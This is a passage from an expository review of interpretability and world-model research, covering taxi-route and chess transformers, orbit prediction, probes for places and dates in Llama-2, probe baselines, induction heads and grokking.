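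Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. Their algorithm added a false street only when a route required it. Some streets on the resulting map were labelled north-west but ran east, and others would have needed flyovers. The researchers then took correct routes and mislabelled turns at random, at the same rate as the model's errors. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, which suggests that the model's errors were not just random.

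They ran similar tests on general-purpose language models from 2024, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 for compression. It often accepted a further statement after one set of clues and rejected it after another set that left the same seating arrangements possible. This result concerns only the answers those models gave, and it is weak evidence about what newer models do.

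### The map inside the taxi model

A map reconstructed from a model's routes depends on both what the model represents and how reliably it uses that representation. To separate the two, *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the random-walk model's activations and found a much better map than its routes suggest.

The researchers identified a direction in the activations for each intersection. At the best layer, they could recognise 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy on new rides. They then shifted the model's encoded position to an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the model responded in at least one case with the turn that would reach the destination from the new position. The activations also represent the streets, though less clearly. When the researchers inserted an intersection's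 direction and gave the model a turn, activation along the direction for the correct next intersection increased the most for 77% of streets, and was among the five largest increases for 93%.

The failures come from how the model stores this map. It represents thousands of intersections as directions in a small part of the residual stream. These directions overlap, so activity for one intersection can partly activate others. This is often harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. If the model confuses two of them, its next turn is still legal, and it can recover its position from the record of recent turns.

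The test routes were harder for this arrangement than the training rides. Training rides typically started nine moves from their destination, while the test pairs were a median of 32 moves apart. When a taxi was still far from its destination late in a long ride, the signal for its true position weakened, noise increased, and a wrong intersection could take its place. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the noise, the probability of illegal turns fell by 63% to 90%, depending on the kind of failure. Forced detours caused the same problem by repeatedly pushing the taxi away from its destination.

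Their result also shows that a model can get a low compression score because the rest of the ride is difficult, even when it recognises that two routes have led to the same place. They checked 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, and the model represented the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. Moving the destination further away reduced the compression score from 0.98 to 0.17, even though the model still located both taxis correctly 99.8% of the time.

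This strongly supports treating internal structure and perfect behaviour as separate questions, as Li and colleagues do in their definition of a world model. They pointed out that a program could behave perfectly without a world model, and the taxi network is an example of the reverse, a model that has a map but still makes mistakes. Even a good map is of limited use if the model doesn't keep track of the taxi's location. But Beckmann and colleagues did their detailed analysis on the random-walk model, and its map doesn't guarantee that the models trained on shortest routes, which did far worse on every new test, contain a comparable one.

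### Planetary orbits and the wrong force law

Another way to look for a world model is to see what carries over to a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it, which means they continued its training on a small new dataset, to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives the size of this force as

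$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun and $r$ is the distance between them.

The model's force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues looked for the law that the predictions followed in five samples of solar systems, using symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They got a different formula for each sample. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method given the true positions, velocities and masses recovered Newton's law every time.

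A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the model couldn't have inferred the mass from the planet's path. This makes the formula test somewhat unfair, although the researchers tried to compensate by including two force readings from each test orbit in the training data. In a separate test on our own solar system, they rescaled the forces for each planet to remove the effect of mass, and the model still did badly.

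The more serious objection is that predicting orbits doesn't require forces. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, so a model could have learned Kepler's description instead. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *From Kepler to Newton* and first found a problem with the tokens used by Vafa and colleagues, who had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. The network therefore started with no information about which bins were neighbours. After training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token vectors with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, a network can't work out distances or a force that depends on them.

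Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise so that small errors wouldn't accumulate. When a network was given 100 past positions, probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) but the forces less well (about 0.9). When it was given only two, probes recovered the forces better than the ellipse, with an $R^2$ of 0.999 for the forces. The networks given more positions also made better predictions, so training them to predict accurately didn't favor Newton's description.

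Failing to learn Newton's law is therefore not evidence of having no model of orbits. But Liu and colleagues used only probes, so they didn't show that their networks computed with either description. The force result is also less striking than it sounds. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is roughly

$$2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the current position and $\mathbf{a}$ is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network that has two positions and predicts the third already has most of what a probe needs to find the force.

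### Chess against an opponent that wants an illegal move

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) test for soundness, the property of never producing a continuation that the true rules forbid. If $W(s)$ is the set of legal moves after a legal sequence $s$, and $m(s)$ is the model's move, a sound model satisfies

$$m(s) \in W(s)$$

for every $s$ after which a legal move exists. One illegal move is enough to show that a model is unsound. A sound model doesn't have to be able to produce every legal move, which would be a harder requirement.

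They trained 24 chess models with 86 million parameters each, using six collections of games and four training objectives. Three collections contained random legal games, and the other three contained one each of high-quality games, games by the chess program Stockfish, and human games from Lichess. The objectives were predicting the next token, predicting all the legal options at once, and a version of each that included a board probe in training.

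Each model then played Black from 1,000 different openings. Its opponent made only legal moves and won if the model replied with an illegal move or wrongly predicted that the game was over. Balogh and Jelasity tried five ways of choosing the opponent's moves. Against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, they had these success rates:

| How the opponent chooses among its legal moves | Games won |
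|---|---|
| The move that makes some illegal reply most probable | 97% |
| A random move | 67% |
| The move after which the probed board is most wrong | 54% |
| The move the model gives the lowest probability | 52% |
| The move the model gives the highest probability | 17% |

None of the 24 models was sound. The model in the table made legal moves 99.86% of the time in ordinary test games. At that rate, it would break the rules in only about 7% of games in which it made 50 moves. An opponent that looks for weaknesses therefore reveals far more of them than ordinary games do.

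The success rates include failures other than not knowing how pieces move. About half of the strongest opponent's wins came when a model wrongly predicted that the game was over. Against random play, illegal moves and false endings account for only 26 of the 67 percentage points. Balogh and Jelasity found that many models suddenly became very unreliable after 150 moves, the maximum length of a training game, which may explain much of the rest.

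The next-token model trained on 16 million human games seemed considerably sounder when games began with openings from its training data. The strongest opponent beat it in only about 39% of those games. When games began with 60 random moves, the figure rose to 86%. The model had learned to make legal moves in the kinds of position people reach, but not rules that held in every position.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of the models, the board found by the probe had no causal role in choosing moves. An opponent that chose moves to confuse the probe was a weak attacker. When it did force an illegal move from the model in the table, that move was legal on the probed board only 14% of the time, so errors in the probed board can't explain most of these illegal moves. Training a probe together with the model made the probed board almost perfect, yet the strongest opponent still won 98%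 of games.

This is good evidence that the probed board didn't control the moves, but it doesn't rule out a board elsewhere in the network that did. The probes read only the last layer, and by then a model may already have used the board to find its moves. Balogh and Jelasity also didn't edit the board. Editing the activations of other Othello and chess models did change their moves, as the previous section described, so the two sets of results are compatible.

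### What a bag of heuristics looks like

In 2024, researchers traced parts of Othello-GPT's computation and concluded that it probably works out the board with many independent rules, each covering a small area. One rule applies when a player has just moved to A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty. The first two layers then shift the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", meaning owned by the player who just moved, presumably because a move at the end of a line often flips the discs next to it. If B4 or C4 still belongs to the player about to move, the rule is wrong and later layers have to correct the mistake.

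Other rules predict legal moves from the board. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, and for about 75% of them, a single neuron in one of three later layers detected the pattern almost perfectly. Some neurons responded mainly to the number of moves played so far, which is a useful shortcut because corners and edges are rarely legal early in a random game.

These rules are heuristics, but some of them compute the state of the board and others use it, so finding them doesn't show that the model has no representation of the board. Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it can't replay a 60-move game one move at a time in a single run. It has to check many lines of discs in parallel. If it repeats the same check for every line, the computation can look like a long list of separate rules even though a short description would cover them all. The researchers couldn't rule out such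 a description.

How completely the rules cover the game matters more. In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello-GPT, and the version trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression. In their later study, they trained Mamba, a different kind of network, to predict Othello moves and then fine-tuned it to output the board. Its boards were often wrong in detail but still gave exactly the right set of legal moves. The network had recovered enough of the board to predict moves but was less reliable about the rest.

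Even so, that partial knowledge was useful for other tasks. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to predict which colour had more discs. One that had already learned to predict moves was correct 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch. The Othello results therefore support the view that a partial world model can coexist with heuristics and may be made of them.

### How much depends on training

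Training data affects consistency, but it is harder to say which property of the data is responsible. The Othello-GPT trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression, and when a program replaced 10% of its moves with random legal ones, only 5% of its games stayed legal. The version trained on random games was almost unaffected, but it also had much more training data. The taxi models differed in both the amount of data and model size. The one with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on 91 million random walks, while the one with 89 million parameters was trained on 2.9 million shortest routes.

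In the chess experiments, training on more data of the same kind made the next-token model fail less often against random play, but did little to stop the strongest opponent, which was looking for failures. Increasing the number of random training games from 500,000 to 10 million reduced random play's success rate against the model from 95% to 67%. The strongest opponent's success rate fell only from 99.6% to 97.2%.

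Some of the taxi failures may also reflect unfinished training. Teoh and colleagues found that performance usually hadn't levelled off after one pass through the data, which was the original amount of training, so they trained their own taxi models for six passes.

Changing the training objective can help, but training a model to predict further ahead isn't enough by itself. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model on two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. When it had to predict two steps ahead, it also strengthened a link from A to D that never occurred in the data, because C and D both lead to E. In larger models, the researchers also required each predicted internal state to match the one the model later reaches. This produced more legal routes in Manhattan and made the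 models more robust to disturbances.

In the chess study, the model trained on 10 million random games lasted an average of 52 moves against the strongest opponent. Training on all the legal moves raised that average to 81, but the model still lost 99% of its games. The evidence supports the claim that better training can make world models more consistent, but none of these changes has produced a sound chess model.

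### People's models are patchy too

People also navigate and reason with incomplete models. Many think Reno is east of San Diego because Nevada is east of California, but Reno is further west. They still have a mental map of the United States, so perfect consistency is too strict a requirement for a system to count as functionally analogous to intelligence.

But this reply has the least direct evidence, because none of these studies gave people the same tests. A person who learned chess from a rulebook might overlook a check in a complicated position, but would usually understand the mistake when someone pointed it out. The chess models had no such opportunity, so we can't tell from their failures whether their gaps resemble human ones.

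## Do language models represent places and times, or only word associations?

The full hidden state behind ordinary text is unknown, but some facts that text reflects are easy to look up, such as where a city is or when a person died. Researchers can use these facts to search large language models for a rough map and timeline.

### Coordinates in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) studied Llama-2, a family of models from Meta with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They ran the names of 39,585 places through each model, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name, and fitted a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from it. On places left out of the fitting, the probe for the largest model reached an $R^2$ of 0.91.

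They also tested two smaller areas and three kinds of date. For the largest model, the scores were 0.86 for places in the United States and only 0.36 for places in New York City. The scores for dates were 0.84 for the years of historical figures' deaths, 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books, and 0.75 for the dates of newspaper headlines. Larger models generally had higher scores, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones.

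Gurnee and Tegmark used the experiment to ask whether the models learn "superficial statistics" or representations that reflect the real world. They took the results as evidence of such representations, and concluded that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

They also noticed that the probe could succeed even if the model had no map. Suppose the model only has a feature for each country, such as "is in Peru". The probe could learn from its training examples that places with this feature are about 9 degrees south of the equator, and put every Peruvian town near the middle of Peru. The model would then contain only a list of countries, with their locations stored in the probe.

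To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark refitted the probe, leaving out one country at a time. They scored each prediction by the share of other places that the probe put closer to the true location, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Leaving out a place's own country raised the average error in the largest model from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong position. They called this weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own, because features for regions that cross national borders could produce the same result.

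### Why the months form a circle

The map may not require a language model. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that simple counts of which words occur near each other can produce maps and timelines. Its clearest example is the months of the year, which earlier researchers had found arranged in a circle inside language models.

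The derivation starts with a score for each pair of words:

$$M_{ij} = \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}.$$

$P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their overall frequencies. The score is positive if the two words occur together more often than by chance. Algorithms for static word embeddings, such as word2vec, in effect choose one vector per word so that the dot product of any two vectors approximates the pair's score.

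In Wikipedia, the score for two months depends almost entirely on the gap between them. January and March therefore have about the same score as April and June, and December and January have about the same score as January and February. Suppose the score falls steadily from 0.6 for a month with itself to −0.6 for months half a year apart. The algorithm must then find twelve vectors whose dot products follow this pattern.

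A circle does this well. If the months sit 30 degrees apart on a circle of radius $r$, the dot product of two months with a gap of $g$ is $r^2\cos(30°g)$, which also depends only on the gap. With $r^2 = 0.5$, the match is already close:

| Gap in months | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score to match | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| Dot product on the circle | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.43 | −0.50 |

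Smaller circles in further dimensions, which the months go round two or more times, make up the difference. If $C(g)$ is the score at gap $g$, the vector for month $m$ is

$$w_m = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{6}}\,\bigl[\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos(30°m),\ \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin(30°m),\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos(60°m),\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\sin(60°m),\ \dots\bigr],$$

$$\lambda_k = \sum_g C(g)\cos(30°kg),$$

where the sum runs over all twelve months. In this example $\lambda_1$ is about 3.0 and the next largest is 0.4, so the first circle dominates. Karkada and colleagues prove that this follows whenever the scores depend only on the gap and the vectors have enough dimensions. The embedding algorithm needs no information about calendars beyond the counts.

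The same reasoning applies to time and place. Historical years form an open curve with ripples because they have a beginning and an end. For the US states, Karkada and colleagues wrote down a formula in which the score depends only on the distance between two states. The main patterns it predicted also appeared in word embeddings and in the language model Gemma 2 2B. They also proved that a linear probe can recover coordinates from such patterns, as Gurnee and Tegmark's probes did.

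Karkada and colleagues found that the months still formed a circle in the right order after they removed the influence of sentences that mention two months together. In the table of scores, they set every entry for a pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance. They then made embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They left May out of the analysis because it is also a verb.

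The circle survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so neighbouring months have similar scores with many other words. Embeddings with 25,000 dimensions could reproduce the zeros exactly, but these have only 1,000, so they keep the strongest patterns in the table, including the season, which affects many words. The deletion changed only 144 of the table's 625 million entries. Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, whereas the words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

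The circle could therefore still come from word associations even if a model's training text contained no direct statements about the order of the months.

### Static embeddings on the same test

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated two of Gurnee and Tegmark's tests with static word embeddings in place of a language model's activations. The vector for each name was the average of its words' vectors, so "Caspian Sea" was the average of "Caspian" and "sea". Three standard sets of embeddings reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for place coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

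Some of the associations behind these scores are easy to recognise. The vectors for places further east are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the vectors for places further west are closer to those for "ucla" and "purdue", two American universities. Together, these associations help a probe estimate longitude, even though none of the words refers to it directly.

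Llama-2-7B scored considerably higher, at about 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death. Barenholtz found that most of this advantage came from getting the right country or century. Using the average position of a place's country as the prediction would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. For year of death, the right century is enough to score almost exactly 1, because the historical figures span nearly 2,800 years. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for GloVe, one of the static embeddings. Within centuries, no correlation for year of death exceeded 0.12.

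Averaged word vectors also have the disadvantage that they can't distinguish people or places with the same name. Barenholtz therefore tried vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which are still static but give Paris in France and Paris in Texas separate entries. On the places and people with such a vector, the results were:

| Representation | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error | $R^2$, year of death | Median error |
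|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors from Wikipedia | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Vectors for Wikipedia articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors predict coordinates as well as the language model Pythia-2.8B when measured by $R^2$, but their typical error is twice as large. Their task is also easier, because the researcher has already identified the place each name refers to. Barenholtz treats them as proof that fixed associations can achieve such scores and does not consider them a fair competitor to a transformer.

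The weak ordering within countries also appears to understate what Llama-2-7B represents. Barenholtz removed everything in its activations that linearly identified a place's country, then fitted a new probe to what was left. The correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. A probe fitted to the whole world apparently captures mostly the differences between countries and misses some of the finer detail. Also removing the part that a linear map from static word vectors could predict reduced the correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39, so such a map cannot explain most of the ordering within countries.

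With whole continents held out, every representation did worse than a constant guess at the average position of the held-out places. A probe on Llama-2-7B fitted without any places in the Americas misplaced them by a median of 152 degrees of longitude. This is a severe test, since a linear probe must extrapolate well beyond the examples it was fitted to. Results for time were slightly more favourable to the language models. When Barenholtz held out long blocks of years, Llama-2-7B scored 0.19, while GloVe and Word2Vec scored below zero.

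### Floors, ceilings and headroom

These comparisons show that a probe score means little without a baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading each score between two reference points. The floor is the score that simple features of the input can achieve, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

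$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

For the coordinates of places around the world, Garg predicted location from the spelling of each name, using only counts of two to four consecutive characters. This gave a floor of 0.61. The probe on the largest Llama-2 model had scored 0.91. No one knows the true ceiling, so Garg set it to 1, the highest possible value, which gives

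$$U = \frac{0.91 - 0.61}{1 - 0.61} = \frac{0.30}{0.39} \approx 0.77.$$

The probe recovered 77% of the gap, so spelling explains much of the raw score but not most of what remains. Garg applied the method to several other published claims:

| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Places in the United States | 0.46 | 0.86 | 75% |
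| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Year of death | 0.60 | 0.83 | 58% |
| Othello discs, mine or theirs | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Othello discs, black or white | 0.80 | 0.74 | below the floor |
| Truth, from number comparisons to translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
| A user's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | too little headroom to judge |

The scores for Othello, truth and age are accuracies, and the rest are $R^2$. All the probes in the table are linear.

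In New York, many place names contain a borough or a number, and spelling alone does about as well as the largest Llama-2 model. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models might form detailed maps of individual cities, but we can't tell from these scores whether the model has such a map or just makes better use of the names. Their own test raises the same doubt, because the largest model's error rose to 0.43, close to chance, when they left out a borough.

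For Othello, Garg's floor used which player had placed each disc and how long ago, but ignored flips. A linear probe for black and white did worse than this floor, so its result is not evidence that the model tracks flips. A linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" recovered 92% of the headroom, which in this case comes entirely from flips. This supports Nanda and colleagues' account of the board, using a much stronger baseline than an untrained network.

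Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. On comparisons of numbers, the wording alone gives the answer 97% to 99% of the time, so a high score on those statements shows very little. But probes trained on number comparisons also worked on translations between Spanish and English, where wording learned from the comparisons was no help. A probe trained only on "larger than" statements failed on "smaller than" statements, where it was right 7% of the time in a model with 13 billion parameters and 55% of the time in one with 70 billion. The evidence supports a direction for truth that applies across some subjects, provided the probe's training statements don't tie truth to one wording.

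Probes for users' age, gender, education and economic status had reached accuracies of 94% to 98%. Garg's text classifier reached 92% to 98% using the words of the conversations. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had written these conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the text itself contained clues to that attribute. A model may still represent its users' attributes, but the probes' accuracies on these conversations don't establish that it does.

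The answer depends on the baseline. For world places, Llama-2-7B recovers 70% of the headroom between a spelling baseline and a perfect score of 1, but only about half of the headroom above Barenholtz's article vectors. The spelling baseline measures what can be predicted from a place's name alone, while the article vectors add what Wikipedia associates with the place. A better text classifier would raise the baseline and lower every share of headroom recovered, while a realistic ceiling below 1 would raise the positive shares.

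Even recent work sometimes lacks such a comparison. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) put presidential speeches roughly in date order along an axis from early speeches to late ones, and took this as further evidence of grounded representations. For news articles, they also built axes from randomly chosen dates. That control can rule out chance, but not the simpler explanation that the words used in public life change from year to year.

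### Are word statistics an alternative to the world?

The deflationary results seem to force a choice between a map of the world and a summary of word associations. But word associations have the shape they do largely because of the world. In Karkada and colleagues' model of the seasons, the probability of word $i$ at time of year $t$ is

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\bigl(1 + g(t - t_i)\bigr),$$

where $t_i$ is the time of year when the word is most common and $g$ describes how its use falls away on either side. Averaging over the year makes the score for any two words depend only on how far apart their times are, which is the condition that produces the circle. On this account, people write about skiing in winter, the word counts record the habit, and compressing the counts recovers the calendar. A model trained only on text has no other way to acquire a map, so finding its source in word statistics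 doesn't show that the map is false or superficial.

The distinction still matters where text differs from the world it describes. The curve of historical years in Karkada and colleagues' embeddings has kinks at the two World Wars because Wikipedia contains so many articles about them. At those points, the embeddings reflect what people wrote rather than the even passage of time.

Williams (2025) gives a philosophical version of this point in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Almost any structure corresponds to something under some mapping, so correspondence is not enough for representation. A match between a model and the world may also be a by-product of a closer match between the model and language. On the view Williams examines, a structure represents something only if a system uses the correspondence and succeeds because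 the correspondence is accurate.

Williams's example is the place cells in a rat's brain, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations are strongly connected, and according to several theories, the brain uses these connections to find the shortest route to a goal. If these theories are right, the pattern of connections is a map because the rat plans with it. A static embedding has no comparable role until another process uses it. Llama-2 has many later layers that could use a map, but we can't tell from a probe whether they do.

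### What evidence of use can add

We can't tell from a higher probe score whether a model uses a map or a set of associations, because good enough associations contain the same information. But changing the representation should have different effects in the two cases. If the model uses a map, moving a city on it should change the model's answers to fit the city's new location.

Gurnee and Tegmark held one neuron in Llama-2-7B at different values while the model completed sentences about when a song, a film and a book were written. The predicted decade changed in all three cases. This shows that the neuron affects the dates the model predicts, but a neuron that represented the vocabulary of a particular era could have the same effect.

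In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) altered spatial representations in two older models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. This affected both next-word prediction and performance on a task that needed geographic information, which is more direct evidence that a language model uses the representations that researchers find with probes.

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied layouts described in the prompt. They gave a small Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table." In a reduced space of its activations, the directions for "above" and "below" were nearly opposite, and the direction for "above and right" was close to the sum of those for "above" and "right." Adding one of these directions to the activations shifted the relation in the model's output. However, the prompts contained the relation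 words, so a probe could score very high by detecting those words alone, and the researchers judged the edits by whether the matching word appeared in the output. The directions could therefore represent the words rather than positions in space.

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) concludes that the language models it tested encode space in fragments that only weakly influence their decisions. Probes recovered spatial variables with an $R^2$ of at most 0.37 to 0.40, and replacing activations in the middle layers shifted the answers towards a different spatial path. But the features for relations, orientation and coordinates had little in common.

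A stricter test would change a city's position in the model's representation, then ask the model for the city's time zone and its distance and direction from several other cities. If the model uses a single map, all the answers should change together by calculable amounts, whereas only some would change if it uses separate associations. The edits to Othello-GPT met a similar standard, because changing one disc added and removed the moves that the rules require. Barenholtz suggests testing models on places and events whose described location or date conflicts with what their names would suggest.

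A representation that comes from word statistics can still pass such tests. Karkada and colleagues cite research in which language models use their circular arrangements of cyclic concepts to do arithmetic, such as finding the month five months after November. Counts of neighbouring words are enough to produce the circle, but to add, the model also needs a mechanism for moving around it.

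## How do internal mechanisms form during training?

A network starts with random parameters, so any mechanism, such as one for moving around a circle of months, has to develop during training. Researchers can follow that development through checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at intervals. The research organisation EleutherAI has published checkpoints for Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and several of the studies below use them.

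### Word counts come first

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested Pythia checkpoints on two kinds of artificial text. In the first, a program drew each token independently, according to how often it occurs in the training data. In the second, it drew each token according to how often it follows the previous one. A model that has learned only token frequencies would predict the first kind of text as well as possible, and one that has learned only pair frequencies would do the same for the second. A model that has learned more will predict tokens that fit the grammar and topic of ordinary text, so it will do worse on both.

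The loss on both kinds of text fell steeply, reached a low point between about steps 64 and 256, and then rose until about step 1,000. (A step is one update of the parameters, and a full Pythia run has 143,000.) The low point came earlier for single tokens than for pairs. The rise suggests that the models had begun to rely on patterns in real text that are missing from the artificial text.

Later in training, the loss fell again. By then, the models seemed to infer the type of text from earlier tokens. This is in-context learning, in which a model uses information in its input to predict better without any change to its parameters.

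It is less clear why networks learn simple statistics first. Belrose and colleagues argue mathematically that averages and pairwise correlations should affect the loss before more complicated patterns do. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on training, suggests that networks may just learn common patterns first, and that these may happen to be simple in natural data.

A simple pattern can also be broad and abstract. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes models that learned an artificial language with nested categories of words. Early in training, the models followed the broadest categories and ignored the narrower restrictions, so they predicted sequences they had never seen. They did not start with small groups of words and gradually merge them.

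### How an induction head completes a pattern

Induction heads, which raise the probability of whatever followed the current token last time, are among the first mechanisms to go beyond such statistics. Suppose the input is A B C A. The model needs two attention heads in different layers to predict B:

1. At the position of B, a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous position and adds a record to the residual stream that the previous token was A.
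2. At the second A, the induction head computes a query that matches this record, so it attends strongly to B.
3. The induction head copies B's identity into the stream at the second A, which raises the probability that the next token is B.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew from less than 0.2 bits to about 0.6 bits between 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed roughly constant. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models, which can't link heads across layers to form induction heads, did not show this jump in in-context learning.

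After this period, a model was much better at completing the name "Dursleys" in the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, where the name had already appeared. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". We would expect a model that copies patterns to make this mistake.

Two experiments tested whether induction heads caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each position's key could include information about the previous token, so an earlier head no longer had to supply it. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. In the other experiment, removing the induction heads from small models without feed-forward units eliminated almost all their in-context learning. For large models, the researchers had only correlations, from as few as 15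 checkpoints, and other mechanisms may have formed at the same time.

Induction heads may develop less suddenly than the loss suggests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on AI models' internals, describes controlled experiments in which many heads gradually became more like induction heads, and their combined contributions produced a sharp change. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), heads in the first layer directly helped with predictions early in training. By the end, removing their direct effect on the output reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, because the induction heads in the second layer had taken over.

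### Grokking

Induction heads form while a model is still training on new text, whereas in grokking a network trains repeatedly on the same small set of examples. It first memorises them and then, after much more training, starts to get new ones right. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one of the researchers discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

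In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each number was a separate token, so the input contained no information about numerical order.

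The network soon answered every training example correctly but still did badly on the other pairs. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100%.

### Adding by rotation

The finished network treats numbers as angles, like the hours on a 12-hour clock. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, so the hand points to 2, the remainder when 9 + 5 is divided by 12.

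The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. It can't simply add these to get the cosine and sine of the total, so it uses two trigonometric identities:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y,$$

$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y.$$

For 9, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 5, they are about −0.87 and 0.5. The identities therefore give

$$\cos(x+y) = 0\times(-0.87) - (-1)\times 0.5 = 0.5,$$

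$$\sin(x+y) = (-1)\times(-0.87) + 0\times 0.5 = 0.87,$$

which are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this result. The answer 2 scores 1, while 1 and 3 score 0.87 and 8 scores −1.

With 113 numbers on a single circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which is too close to be reliable. The network therefore uses five circles, on which the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times. Its score for an answer $c$ is approximately

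$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{360°\,k}{113}(a+b-c)\right),$$

where $k$ takes those five values and $\alpha_k$ is the weight on each circle. If all the weights are 1, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues also tested it by removing parts of the output. The loss got much worse when they removed any one of the five frequencies, but fell by 70% when they removed everything except those five. The network was therefore using the rotations, and most of the rest of the output was noise.

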